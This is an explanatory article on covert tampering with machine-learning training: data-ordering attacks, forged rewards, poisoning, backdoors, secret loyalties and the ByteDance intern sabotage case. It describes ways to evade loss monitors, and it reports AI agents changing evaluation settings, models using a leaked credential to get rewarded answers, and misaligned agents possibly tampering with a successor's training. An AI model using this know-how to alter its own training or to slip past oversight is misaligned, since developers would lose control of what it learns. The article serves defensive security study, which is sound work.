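# Covert adversarial access to machine learning training pipelines and reward channels

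## How a model is trained, and where the process can be altered

Covert adversarial access to a training pipeline is an attacker's ability to repeatedly alter the system that trains a machine learning model without its operators knowing. The attacker may be an outsider, an employee or a supplier. The defender is the organisation that trains the model and wants it trained as declared. The attacker can change which examples the model learns from next, what score the system records for the model's behaviour, or how the system turns those scores into new weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The subject belongs to both computer security and machine learning research on how data and rewards shape a finished model.

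Developers rarely release the data and intermediate decisions behind their models. One exception is the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the team's family of six language models, and the team also published the data, code, logs and saved weights. The training run of the largest model, which has about 375 billion weights, shows most of the steps that matter here.

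### From collected text to a batch

In pre-training, the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The K2 flagship was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens from sources that included web crawls, encyclopaedias, scientific papers and code. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, and other organisations' models generated much of that text.

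Filtering comes next. The team ran three quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, sorted each score into one of 20 ordered buckets, and used each document's highest bucket to set its quality tier. A document therefore needs a high score from only one classifier to reach the top tier. The team did not check most of the synthetic text for correctness, either by comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers or by executing the generated code. It reasoned that a wrong step in a long solution amounts to a few mislabelled tokens among thousands of good ones. That seems fair for accidental errors, which tend to point in different directions, but it is less reassuring if someone has chosen the errors to reinforce each other.

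Developers often use someone else's model to filter data for later training stages. *CM2* (2026), a project on training models to use software tools, started with a public set of 310,000 dialogues. Formatting rules cut the set to 280,000, and filtering with OpenAI's GPT-5 then cut it to 30,000.

Data sampling determines which examples go into training next and in what order. The K2 team shuffled its web documents in two passes. It first assigned each document at random to a temporary partition, then shuffled each partition in memory. Fixed random seeds make the result reproducible for the same input and configuration. Each training step of the flagship model used a batch of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 34 million tokens.

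### One weight update

For every batch, the system computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. In language modelling, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the batch. The flagship's loss averaged 0.88 near the end of its first phase, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token.

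The gradient of the loss holds one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way, using a randomly drawn batch in place of the whole dataset:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the vector of weights at step $k$, $\hat{L}_k$ is the mean loss on batch $k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

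Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, and starts with $w = 1$. The batch holds two examples, input 1 with label 3 and input 2 with label 4. The predictions are 1 and 2, both too low by 2, so each squared error is 4. The gradient of $(wx-y)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx-y)$, which gives −4 and −8, with a mean of −6. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−6) = 1.6, and the mean loss on the batch falls from 4 to 1.3.

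Suppose someone changes the second label from 4 to 0. Its gradient becomes +8, the mean becomes +2, and the weight moves to 0.8, away from where the unaltered data would have taken it. If the labels are unchanged but the sampler draws the first example twice, the weight moves to 1.4. If the data and the draw are unaltered but modified code halves the learning rate, it moves to 1.3. In each case, the next training step starts from a weight that looks ordinary.

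Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relies on batches being drawn at random. If every batch is equally likely, the batch gradient equals the gradient over the full dataset on average, though any one batch may be far off. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues pointed out that developers rarely test or enforce this randomness, and that an attacker can exploit the order of genuine examples.

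Large runs use refinements of the basic rule. The K2 team used AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, uses them to scale each step, and slightly shrinks the weights. Because of those averages, a batch also influences later updates. The team also capped the overall length of the gradient at 1.0, and the cap took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the flagship's first phase and 0.5% in its second. Such a cap limits the effect of a single bad batch but offers less protection against someone who can influence thousands of batches.

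### Checkpoints and rollbacks

Large runs often go wrong, so the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, about every 250 steps. Every 30 minutes a monitor checked the recent losses and restarted the run from a checkpoint if they had stayed too high. Engineers ordered deeper rollbacks by hand. The flagship's pre-training went back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. At one point the system resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a deeper rollback allowed training to continue. The finished weights came from one of several chains of checkpoints, and people and scripts chose which chain to keep.

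The monitor tracked only the training loss, so it could miss a drop in performance that the loss didn't reflect. One such drop occurred by accident in the family's 3.7-billion-weight model. Partway through a later stage, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points with no matching jump in the loss, then recovered by the next evaluation.

Weights can also change without any loss or gradient. The flagship's second stage started from the average of four checkpoints. The team later trained five specialist versions and merged them into one model; the merging takes a few minutes.

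### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own behaviour. The state consists of the prompt, the text the model has written so far, and any results returned by tools. An action is the next token or, at a coarser level, the next message or tool call. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. The reward is a number, usually given once, after the model has finished. Each training step draws a prompt, has the model answer it, scores the answer, and adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the model generates its own training material, a false reward at one step also affects the answers that later steps will score.

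Rewards for language models commonly come from one of two sources. A reward model is a second model trained on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits a score $r$ to their choices, usually through

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. Teams do not always train their own. The developers behind *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score open-ended answers for which no exact check exists. Every reward in that stage depended on weights and preference data from outside the project.

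A verifier is a program that checks the model's answer. In the simplest form, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) favors verifiers over a trained reward model because each of its prompts allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the reward model's noise. Using a verifier removes the reward model from the pipeline, but someone still has to write and protect the tests and reference answers.

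In practice, developers can use both sources. The K2 team used exact checks for some tasks and a language model as judge for others, and it set some rewards by hand. On factual questions that have an answer, a correct reply earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer 0.25. Guessing on those questions therefore earns more on average than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in four, so anyone able to edit the 0.25 reward could make the model more or less willing to guess. A credential that the team had placed in the models' test environments mistakenly gave access to private code repositories, where the models could find solutions to their tasks and be rewarded for using them, even if the verifier worked exactly as written.

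### The group-relative advantage

Deciding how much to change the weights takes more than a raw score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now-common method that samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and judges each against the rest.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose only the first of four answers is right, so a verifier scores it 1 and the others 0. Someone then changes the second answer's score to 1.

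| Answer | True score | Advantage | Recorded score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The mean goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.5. Answer B, which is wrong, now gets the same encouragement as the correct answer A. Answer A loses over two fifths of its push, and the update discourages C and D more strongly than before, although nobody touched their scores. (The figures divide by the number of answers in computing the standard deviation. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on that convention; dividing by one fewer would give A an honest advantage of +1.50.)

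Groups in which the answers agree are especially sensitive to changed scores. If all four answers are correct, the standard deviation is zero, and the K2 team discarded such groups because they contain nothing to learn from. Changing one of those scores to 0 returns the group to the batch and gives that correct answer an advantage of −1.73. Changing A's score to 0 in the table above makes all four scores zero, so the group drops out along with its only success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that low variation within a group raises the advantage. With pass-or-fail scores, a lone success in a group of size $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 5.6 in a group of 32, the size the K2 team used for its search specialist.

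That team faced an accidental version of the problem. When a test environment crashes, recording a zero makes a good attempt look like a failure and distorts the advantages of the other attempts in its group. The K2 software therefore drops the whole group if any attempt in it crashed. The rule is sensible, but it gives the crash flag about as much power over the update as the score.

### Three places to act

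Anyone who can publish a web page or a dataset may be able to influence collection and filtering without access to the pipeline. Someone with access can act at three further points.

| Place | What it controls | Components | People behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sampling | Which examples come next, and in what order | Shuffling code, random seeds, storage systems, programs that load batches | Data engineers, storage administrators |
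| Reward channel | The score recorded for each answer | Reward models, judges, verifiers, test environments, logs and the code that joins them | Raters, authors of tests and reference answers, suppliers of models |
| Optimisation stage | How losses and rewards change the weights | Training framework, optimiser settings, processors, checkpoint storage | Framework developers, cluster administrators, engineers on call, cloud and chip suppliers |

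Few of these components have a single owner. Shumailov and colleagues listed the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the sampling software as points from which an attacker could reorder data, and noted that different parties may control them in a large project. Much of the code also comes from outside the project. The K2 reinforcement learning system combines several existing packages, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training another open model family with the developers' own modified copy of verl, an outside package.

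### Terms for describing an attack

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. A threat model sets out who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know. These details affect how an attack is carried out. Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, studied one attacker who could compute the target model's loss directly and another who had no access to the model and had to train a stand-in.

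Data, code and weights have integrity if nobody has changed them without authority. NIST (2025) uses "integrity violation" for an effect on the finished system, which performs against its intended purpose and in line with the attacker's. The two meanings differ because an unauthorised edit may have no effect on behaviour, and a model may learn something harmful from files that nobody tampered with.

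The trusted base consists of the people, code and hardware that must be uncompromised for a security claim to hold. The term comes from computer security, where NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Training needs a wider definition that includes people. For example, the claim that a model was trained on its documents in the declared order depends on the shuffling code, the seed, the storage system and everyone who can edit them.

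Poisoning means adding or altering training examples, labels or rewards to change what a model learns. NIST defines it more broadly to include direct changes to the model or the training process, which it calls "model poisoning".

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is present. Elsewhere in computing, the word means a hidden way past a login or encryption. NIST gives the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. The classifier can still perform normally on pictures without the square.

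## What counts as covert access, and who might have it

People attacking a training pipeline differ in what they can read, what they can change, how long their access lasts, and how much risk of discovery they will accept. Access is covert only if the attacker can make changes and keeps access long enough to repeat them unnoticed. What the attacker can read and how much risk they will accept determine how much they can do with that access.

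Read access is useful even to an attacker who mainly wants to change the pipeline. An attacker who can see the filtering code knows which documents will pass, and one who can see the monitoring knows which changes will set off an alarm. Lasting access also helps, because a single edit has to work the first time and months of further training may undo it, while an attacker who still has access can check the result and try again.

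### Attackers who avoid getting caught

Cryptography has an exact way to express how much risk an attacker will accept. The field traditionally considered two kinds of dishonest participant in a protocol: one who follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages, and one who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell added an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, who may break the rules in any way but does so only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. A protocol has deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ if the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$ and almost never accuse someone who is honest.

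Random checking is one way to achieve this. Suppose one participant must prepare a scrambled computation that the other cannot inspect without spoiling its secrecy. The first prepares ten copies, and the second opens nine at random and uses the tenth. A single corrupt copy goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, so the deterrence factor is 0.9. Raising that figure close to 1 would take many more copies, and the weaker guarantee is meant to avoid that extra work.

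Whether a given factor deters anyone depends on the stakes. If undetected cheating gains the attacker $G$ and getting caught costs $L$, cheating pays on average only when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G > \varepsilon L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

An attacker who would lose nine times as much if caught as they would gain by succeeding stops when the chance of detection reaches 10%. One who would lose only a quarter of the gain continues until it reaches 80%. Repeated changes add to the risk, so an attacker who makes 20, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once.

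In cryptography, the deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ follows from the design of the protocol and holds whatever the cheater tries. An ordinary training pipeline has no such guarantee. Its operators have alarms of unknown sensitivity, and a crash or a jump in the loss rarely reveals who caused it. An attacker who can read the alarms can choose changes that avoid them, which lowers $\varepsilon$ for that attacker alone.

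### Borderline cases

Someone who posts poisoned pages on the public web can change only their own pages. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from hidden changes, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past the model's safety guardrails. An outsider like this cannot control whether the text survives filtering or how strongly it influences the model, so this kind of poisoning does not count as covert access.

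It seems right to count planting text in public repositories as covert access when the attacker has also broken into the company to learn how it filters its data. *AI Integrity* opens with a hypothetical in which intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, study the company's data filters, and then flood public repositories with text built to pass them. They edit nothing inside the company, but what they have read gives them fairly dependable control over part of the training data.

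A user who rates answers dishonestly is usually an outsider too. Banerjee and Aarne note that attackers could coax bad answers out of a model and then give them a thumbs-up, which would gradually shift later versions if the developer trains on such ratings. But the developer invited the ratings and can expect some to be false. A contractor's employee who scores thousands of answers over several months is in a stronger position, because they are part of the reward channel and could have covert access without breaking into anything.

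A thief who only copies weights or designs does not qualify, because nothing in the training system changes. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the conviction of a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets, neither of which requires altering a model. Copying can still help an attacker tamper later. For instance, stolen weights would let an attacker compute the target model's loss directly. A thief who can also write to the storage can replace the real weights with a doctored set, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack.

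An executive with authority over training is a harder case, because the executive can authorise changes. But the defender wants the model trained as declared, and authority to set the training goals does not include authority to misstate them to the board, the staff or the auditors. A concealed departure from the declared plan therefore falls within the definition even if an executive ordered it, while an openly announced change does not, however objectionable it may be. If everyone in the organisation knows about the departure, no defender is left inside, and the deceived parties are customers and regulators.

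The model under training can also influence its own rewards. If its answer exploits a weak test to earn an undeserved reward, the reward is flawed, but the model didn't need access to do this. A model acting as an agent has access once it can edit the test, the recorded score or the training code. That access is covert if the operators don't know about it, whether or not the model makes the edits with anything like intent.

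### The ByteDance case

One alleged case of tampering, at TikTok's owner ByteDance, has reached court. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in the company's training systems and caused up to $10 million in damage. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports both the posts and ByteDance's reply. The company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for malicious interference with training, but said the claims about the losses and the involvement of 8,000 processors were seriously exaggerated. It also denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large models.

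In a disciplinary notice to staff the following month, the company identified the intern by his surname, Tian, and accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode reported. Company staff also alleged that Tian had repeatedly blamed another intern and had complained to the police about false rumours, according to 廖 (2024) in *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*.

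Tian Keyu gave his own version in October 2026, on a podcast and in an interview with Bloomberg. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he admitted he was wrong to shut down another intern's program, which he did to free computing power for other researchers. Former colleagues responded with a document based on their statements, internal records and code. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 compared the three accounts in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

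| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing a program by hand, with code written by GPT | Altering the training framework and saved weights, and killing processes |
| Affected | One research project | One intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
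| Motive | Dissatisfaction with resource allocation | Anger at an intern who was stopping other people's jobs | Competition for processors |

The former colleagues allege the most elaborate concealment. They claim that Tian first added random noise to the weights of a ready-made text model used by LlamaGen, an image-generation project, then rescaled the weights so that their overall size looked unchanged. One of the project's authors fixed the problem by downloading a fresh copy, without finding the cause. They allege that Tian later altered the machines' installed copies of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. One change made each process shuffle the data differently, so the processes no longer divided it consistently and nobody could reproduce a run. A script also restored the altered files' original dates, owners and permissions.

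The alleged effects looked like ordinary technical problems. At first, runs for Goku, a video-generation project, broke down every day or two. Later they could hardly last two or three hours, and then frequent jumps in the loss made experiments pointless. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. According to the former colleagues, Tian was in the troubleshooting chat and attended the meetings, so he knew what the team planned to check and could adapt his code.

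They say the discovery came by chance. On 30 July 2024, a team member noticed strange data-loading code on one machine. According to the machine's records, only its owner and Tian had logged in. Tian told the team leader that he had wanted to study the code, and the team, with no further evidence, did not pursue the matter that day. The next day, another member found files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training.

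Tian denies touching anyone else's experiments or blaming anyone else. He says he checked with the company before going to the police to find out who had written the online posts, and that he had already apologised at a large internal meeting in late July 2024.

The first court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8-million-yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The outlet also reported that he forfeited his internship pay, but it is unclear whether the 500,000 yuan includes that pay. ByteDance appealed. As of mid-October 2026, the appeal was pending, the judgment was unpublished, and no court was known to have ruled on the former colleagues' allegations.

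Few facts are therefore undisputed. Tian admits interfering with another intern's programs, and a court found a breach of contract. The technical detail comes from people who consider themselves his victims. In their favour, several gave their names, and 凤凰网科技 found that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku paper. By his own account, Tian stopped a few jobs over a short period, which barely amounts to covert access. They describe full covert access, in which he could follow the investigation, alter code and weights for four or five months, and adapt as the risk changed.

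### Sabotage and subversion

On any of these accounts, the interference was sabotage, which makes a model worse or harder to train. Banerjee and Aarne base their analysis on the distinction between sabotage and subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker. Their sabotage category covers attacks that leave the finished model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. They think it quite plausible that attacks on training infrastructure could be used only to slow development, but they leave such attacks out of scope, so the ByteDance allegations mostly fall outside their analysis.

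They expect sabotage to be relatively easy to detect, because benchmarks would expose a weakened model and noise added to its weights would sharply raise the loss. This assumes that the developer knows how well the model should perform. A team trying something new may have no such standard, and large runs such as K2's often fail without an attacker. The LlamaGen allegation, if true, is a partial counterexample, because the noise was in a downloaded component for which the project probably had no loss curve of its own.

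Subversion ranges from simple to highly adaptive. Systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's positions, is at the simple end. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject, although people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears. One of their examples is a drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking, then fails to engage the target.

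An attacker who instils a secret loyalty trains the model to pursue an aim and lets it choose many of its own actions. A backdoored coding model might insert one type of flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. A model secretly loyal to a company could favour that company's products in one conversation and withhold a damaging fact in another, without anyone specifying either act. Backdoors and secret loyalties can overlap, since a trigger can also activate a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same poisoning method might produce either, depending mainly on how capable the model is.

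### Who might attempt it

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, and exposure typically leads to diplomatic trouble or sanctions. In the earlier inequality, $L$ may be small compared with $G$, so even a high chance of detection might not deter them.

Insiders come next, as moderately likely attackers. They already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. The categories overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that US computer-fraud law is untested against employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access, so the threat of prosecution may be a weaker deterrent than it appears. The ByteDance case suggests the same. Tian lost his position and, for now, 500,000 yuan. 字母榜 reported that his new company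 raised nearly $30 million two years later.

They consider terrorist organisations moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since limited skills and budgets would confine them to crude poisoning of public data. They largely set aside financially motivated criminals, because ransomware and data theft offer easier money than, for instance, biasing a model's investment advice and trading ahead of it.

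The remaining group is misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Such an agent might tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability but might soon acquire it. OpenAI has since reported that in July 2026 some of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. This falls short of altering a successor's training, but it involves similar access.

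The ranking is based on judgements about motive and capability, with no data on how often each group attacks. The one case with a substantial public record involves an insider with a workplace grievance. This case is weak evidence against ranking states first, because a competent state operation is much less likely to end up in civil court.

### How much priority secret loyalties deserve

Part of the disagreement over secret loyalties comes from differing definitions. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their most serious category for models that scheme on their own initiative across many situations, which they expect in the near future. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a wider definition. It covers any model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal,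 without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Models that meet this wider definition already exist, at least in the laboratory.

The argument for priority depends on several conditions, one of which is that an attacker can train the loyalty in. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports doing this at three model scales, but with narrow loyalties. People disagree about how much harder a broad one would be. A capable model already contains information about who a well-known principal is and what they want, so the training might only need to connect that information to the model's behaviour. But pursuing someone's interests sensibly in unfamiliar situations is much harder than linking a phrase to an action, and the training may also change unrelated behaviour. Researchers who trained models on insecure code found that the models also gave hostile responses in unrelated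 conversations, a side effect that would give an attacker away. Nobody has measured how much data a broad loyalty would require.

The loyalty also has to stay hidden and survive later training. In laboratory tests, audits that could only question the models rarely found the loyalty. Its survival is less certain because developers keep updating models after release. An attacker therefore cannot just wait until training ends to insert it, and a loyalty inserted early might fade unless the attacker also trains the model to resist correction.

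The model must also be capable enough, and placed well enough, to do serious harm. The most worrying scenario involves AI systems that do AI research, because a model loyal to the attacker could pass that loyalty on to its successors without the attacker's further help. This is the strongest reason to act early, since several generations of models may inherit the loyalty before anyone finds the original tampering.

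Finally, ordinary oversight has to be inadequate. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with loyalties that a developer declares openly, but that secret ones need technical defences. Its real-world example is a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour is troubling, but consulting someone's views does not go as far as advancing their interests, and the behaviour alone does not show that anyone intended it.

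Secret loyalties may still be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise in training by accident. Somebody has to install a loyalty, so a defender with similar skill and computing power can try the same procedure and study the traces it leaves. The attacker will also want to confirm that the installation worked, which implies that some test for it exists. But that test may depend on a trigger that only the attacker knows, and a defender can try only the methods they have thought of.

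Attackers may also leave a record of their instructions. An attacker who needs an AI research assistant's help to install a loyalty has to tell it what to do, and a defender can monitor those conversations. Tian says he had GPT write the program he used, which gives this some support. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker uses an outside assistant or can edit the logs.

Different developers' models are also unlikely to share a loyalty, so a customer could have them check one another's work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers for this reason. This assumes that no attacker has reached all of them and that no developer is so far ahead that the others can't check its work. Developers share suppliers, which weakens this assumption. The K2 and Rufus-Air projects, for example, both relied on other organisations' models.

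Catching an attacker can also prevent the next attempt, whereas finding one accidental flaw does not stop training from producing another. But to prevent further attempts, the defender must identify the culprit and impose a real penalty, which is difficult when the culprit is a foreign state. Even an insider can take a long time to identify. If the former ByteDance colleagues are right, their team spent months debugging before it suspected anyone.

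Auditors' most distinctive advantage is that the list of plausible principals is limited. They can test for loyalty to particular governments, company leaders and senior engineers, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. The measured benefit has been modest so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, detection improved when auditors knew the principal but remained low overall.

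All of these advantages shrink if the principal runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Such an executive could also decide who reads the logs and whether anyone investigates what they contain.

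## Control over which examples are drawn and in what order

An attacker who controls data sampling can alter a model's weights just by choosing which examples come next, without adding or editing any. Because all the training examples are genuine, an audit of the dataset would not detect the attack.

### Why order matters

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient at the current weights, and those weights depend on every earlier batch. Shumailov and colleagues wrote out this dependence for one epoch, a full pass through the dataset. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of batch $j$'s loss at the starting weights $\theta_1$, and let $Q_j$ be the curvature of that loss, the rate at which its gradient changes as the weights move. With $N$ batches and learning rate $\eta$, the weights at the end are

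$$\theta_{\text{end}} = \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} Q_j\, g_k + \text{terms in } \eta^3 \text{ and higher}$$

The first sum adds the gradients of all the batches at the starting weights, so its total is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch $j$ with every earlier batch $k$. Batch $k$ has already moved the weights, so batch $j$ has a different gradient than it would have had at the starting weights. If the two batches swap places, the curvature of $k$ multiplies the gradient of $j$ instead, and the result is usually different.

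Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(θ−1)², with gradient θ−1. Batch B has the loss (3/2)(θ+1)², with gradient 3(θ+1). If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1, where B's gradient is 3.3, and the epoch ends at −0.23. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.3, where A's gradient is −1.3, and the epoch ends at −0.17. The expansion gives the same answers. The first-order term is −0.1 × (−1 + 3) = −0.2 in either order. The second-order term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 with A first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = +0.03 with B first.

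Further training does not remove the gap if the order stays the same. The weight at the end of each epoch settles at about −0.62 if A always comes first and about −0.46 if B does. The combined loss is lowest at −0.5.

Shumailov and colleagues also worked out when sorting the batches by gradient, largest first, is sure to increase the second-order term. For a single weight and normally distributed gradients, a sufficient condition is

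$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch gradients, and $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature. Sorting therefore works best when the batches disagree strongly. Averaging over $B$ randomly chosen examples divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{B}$ and leaves $\mu$ alone, so large random batches weaken the attack. An attacker who can choose which examples share a batch can make the batches disagree again, for instance by filling each one with a single class of image.

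### Experiments on small models

The 2021 experiments covered three kinds of control. Reordering changes the sequence of batches but not their contents. Reshuffling, in the specific sense used there, moves individual examples between batches, with each example still appearing once per epoch. Replacing lets the attacker repeat some examples and omit others.

In most of the tests, the attacker could not see the model. During the first epoch, the attack code passed the data through unchanged, kept a copy, and trained a surrogate, a smaller stand-in model, on the same batches. From then on, it ranked the examples or batches by the surrogate's loss and supplied them from low to high, from high to low, or alternating between the extremes. Loss stood in for the size of the gradient, which takes more computation to measure. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the two may not always correlate, but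 the surrogates worked even though they were much weaker than their targets. For example, LeNet-5, a simple image network from the 1990s, worked as the surrogate in an attack on ResNet-18, a much deeper network.

The tests used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The table gives the lowest test accuracy across the four orderings, with a batch size of 32.

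| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

The reshuffling figures for the photographs understate the damage because each is for the best version of the model, which came from the first epoch, before the attack began. In nearly all later epochs, the model did little better than guessing.

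The large losses from reordering came from runs in which the batches kept the same contents from epoch to epoch. When the system drew new batches every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 3.2 on CIFAR-100. With fixed batches, the models also saw the same random crops and rotations of each photograph repeatedly. The attacked models reached over 99% accuracy on their training data, against 95.5% for the normal one, so some of the loss probably came from memorising those images rather than from the order. Reshuffling still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 55 to 80 points with new batches every epoch. Every figure comes from a single run. Repeated runs varied by 1 to 3 points on photographs and by up to 15 on text, so the AGNews losses are the least certain.

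An attacker who interferes only briefly has far less to hide than one who must interfere throughout training, and can still reduce accuracy long afterward. In another test, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10 of 100, and the other epochs used random order. The most harmful version, in which each batch held a single class, reduced accuracy for more than 90 epochs, up to the end of the run. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss in that epoch left the model about 3% less accurate at epoch 100.

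### Backdoors from unaltered images

These attacks are all sabotage, but replacing batches also allowed subversion, by planting a backdoor using only unaltered images. The attacker computes the gradient that images carrying the trigger would produce, then searches the genuine images for a batch with nearly the same gradient. An update depends only on the sum of the examples' gradients, so the model learns much the same thing from either batch. The attacker sampled 300 batches at random and used the closest match. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

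The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern, an attacker with access to the model got the chosen label on 91% of triggered images. The rate would be about 10% by chance, and it was over 99% for ordinary poisoning with altered images. Without access to the model, the flag pattern worked on 49% to 68% of images, depending on the batch size. Results for this pattern also varied with the label the attacker wanted, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. A trigger made of white lines worked on only 22% to 34% of images with access and 16% to 18% without. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to normal, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor.

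In principle, this attack is easier to catch than pure reordering because some images appear too often and others too rarely. A defender could notice this by counting how often each image appears in training.

### What is known about large language models

It is hard to predict from these results how a large language model would respond. The image models trained on their data for 100 or 200 epochs, so an attacker could repeat a harmful order. Language model pre-training usually covers most of the text only once or a few times. A surrogate model that needs a full epoch to learn what the data contain would be ready too late, although an insider who can read the stored dataset does not need to wait.

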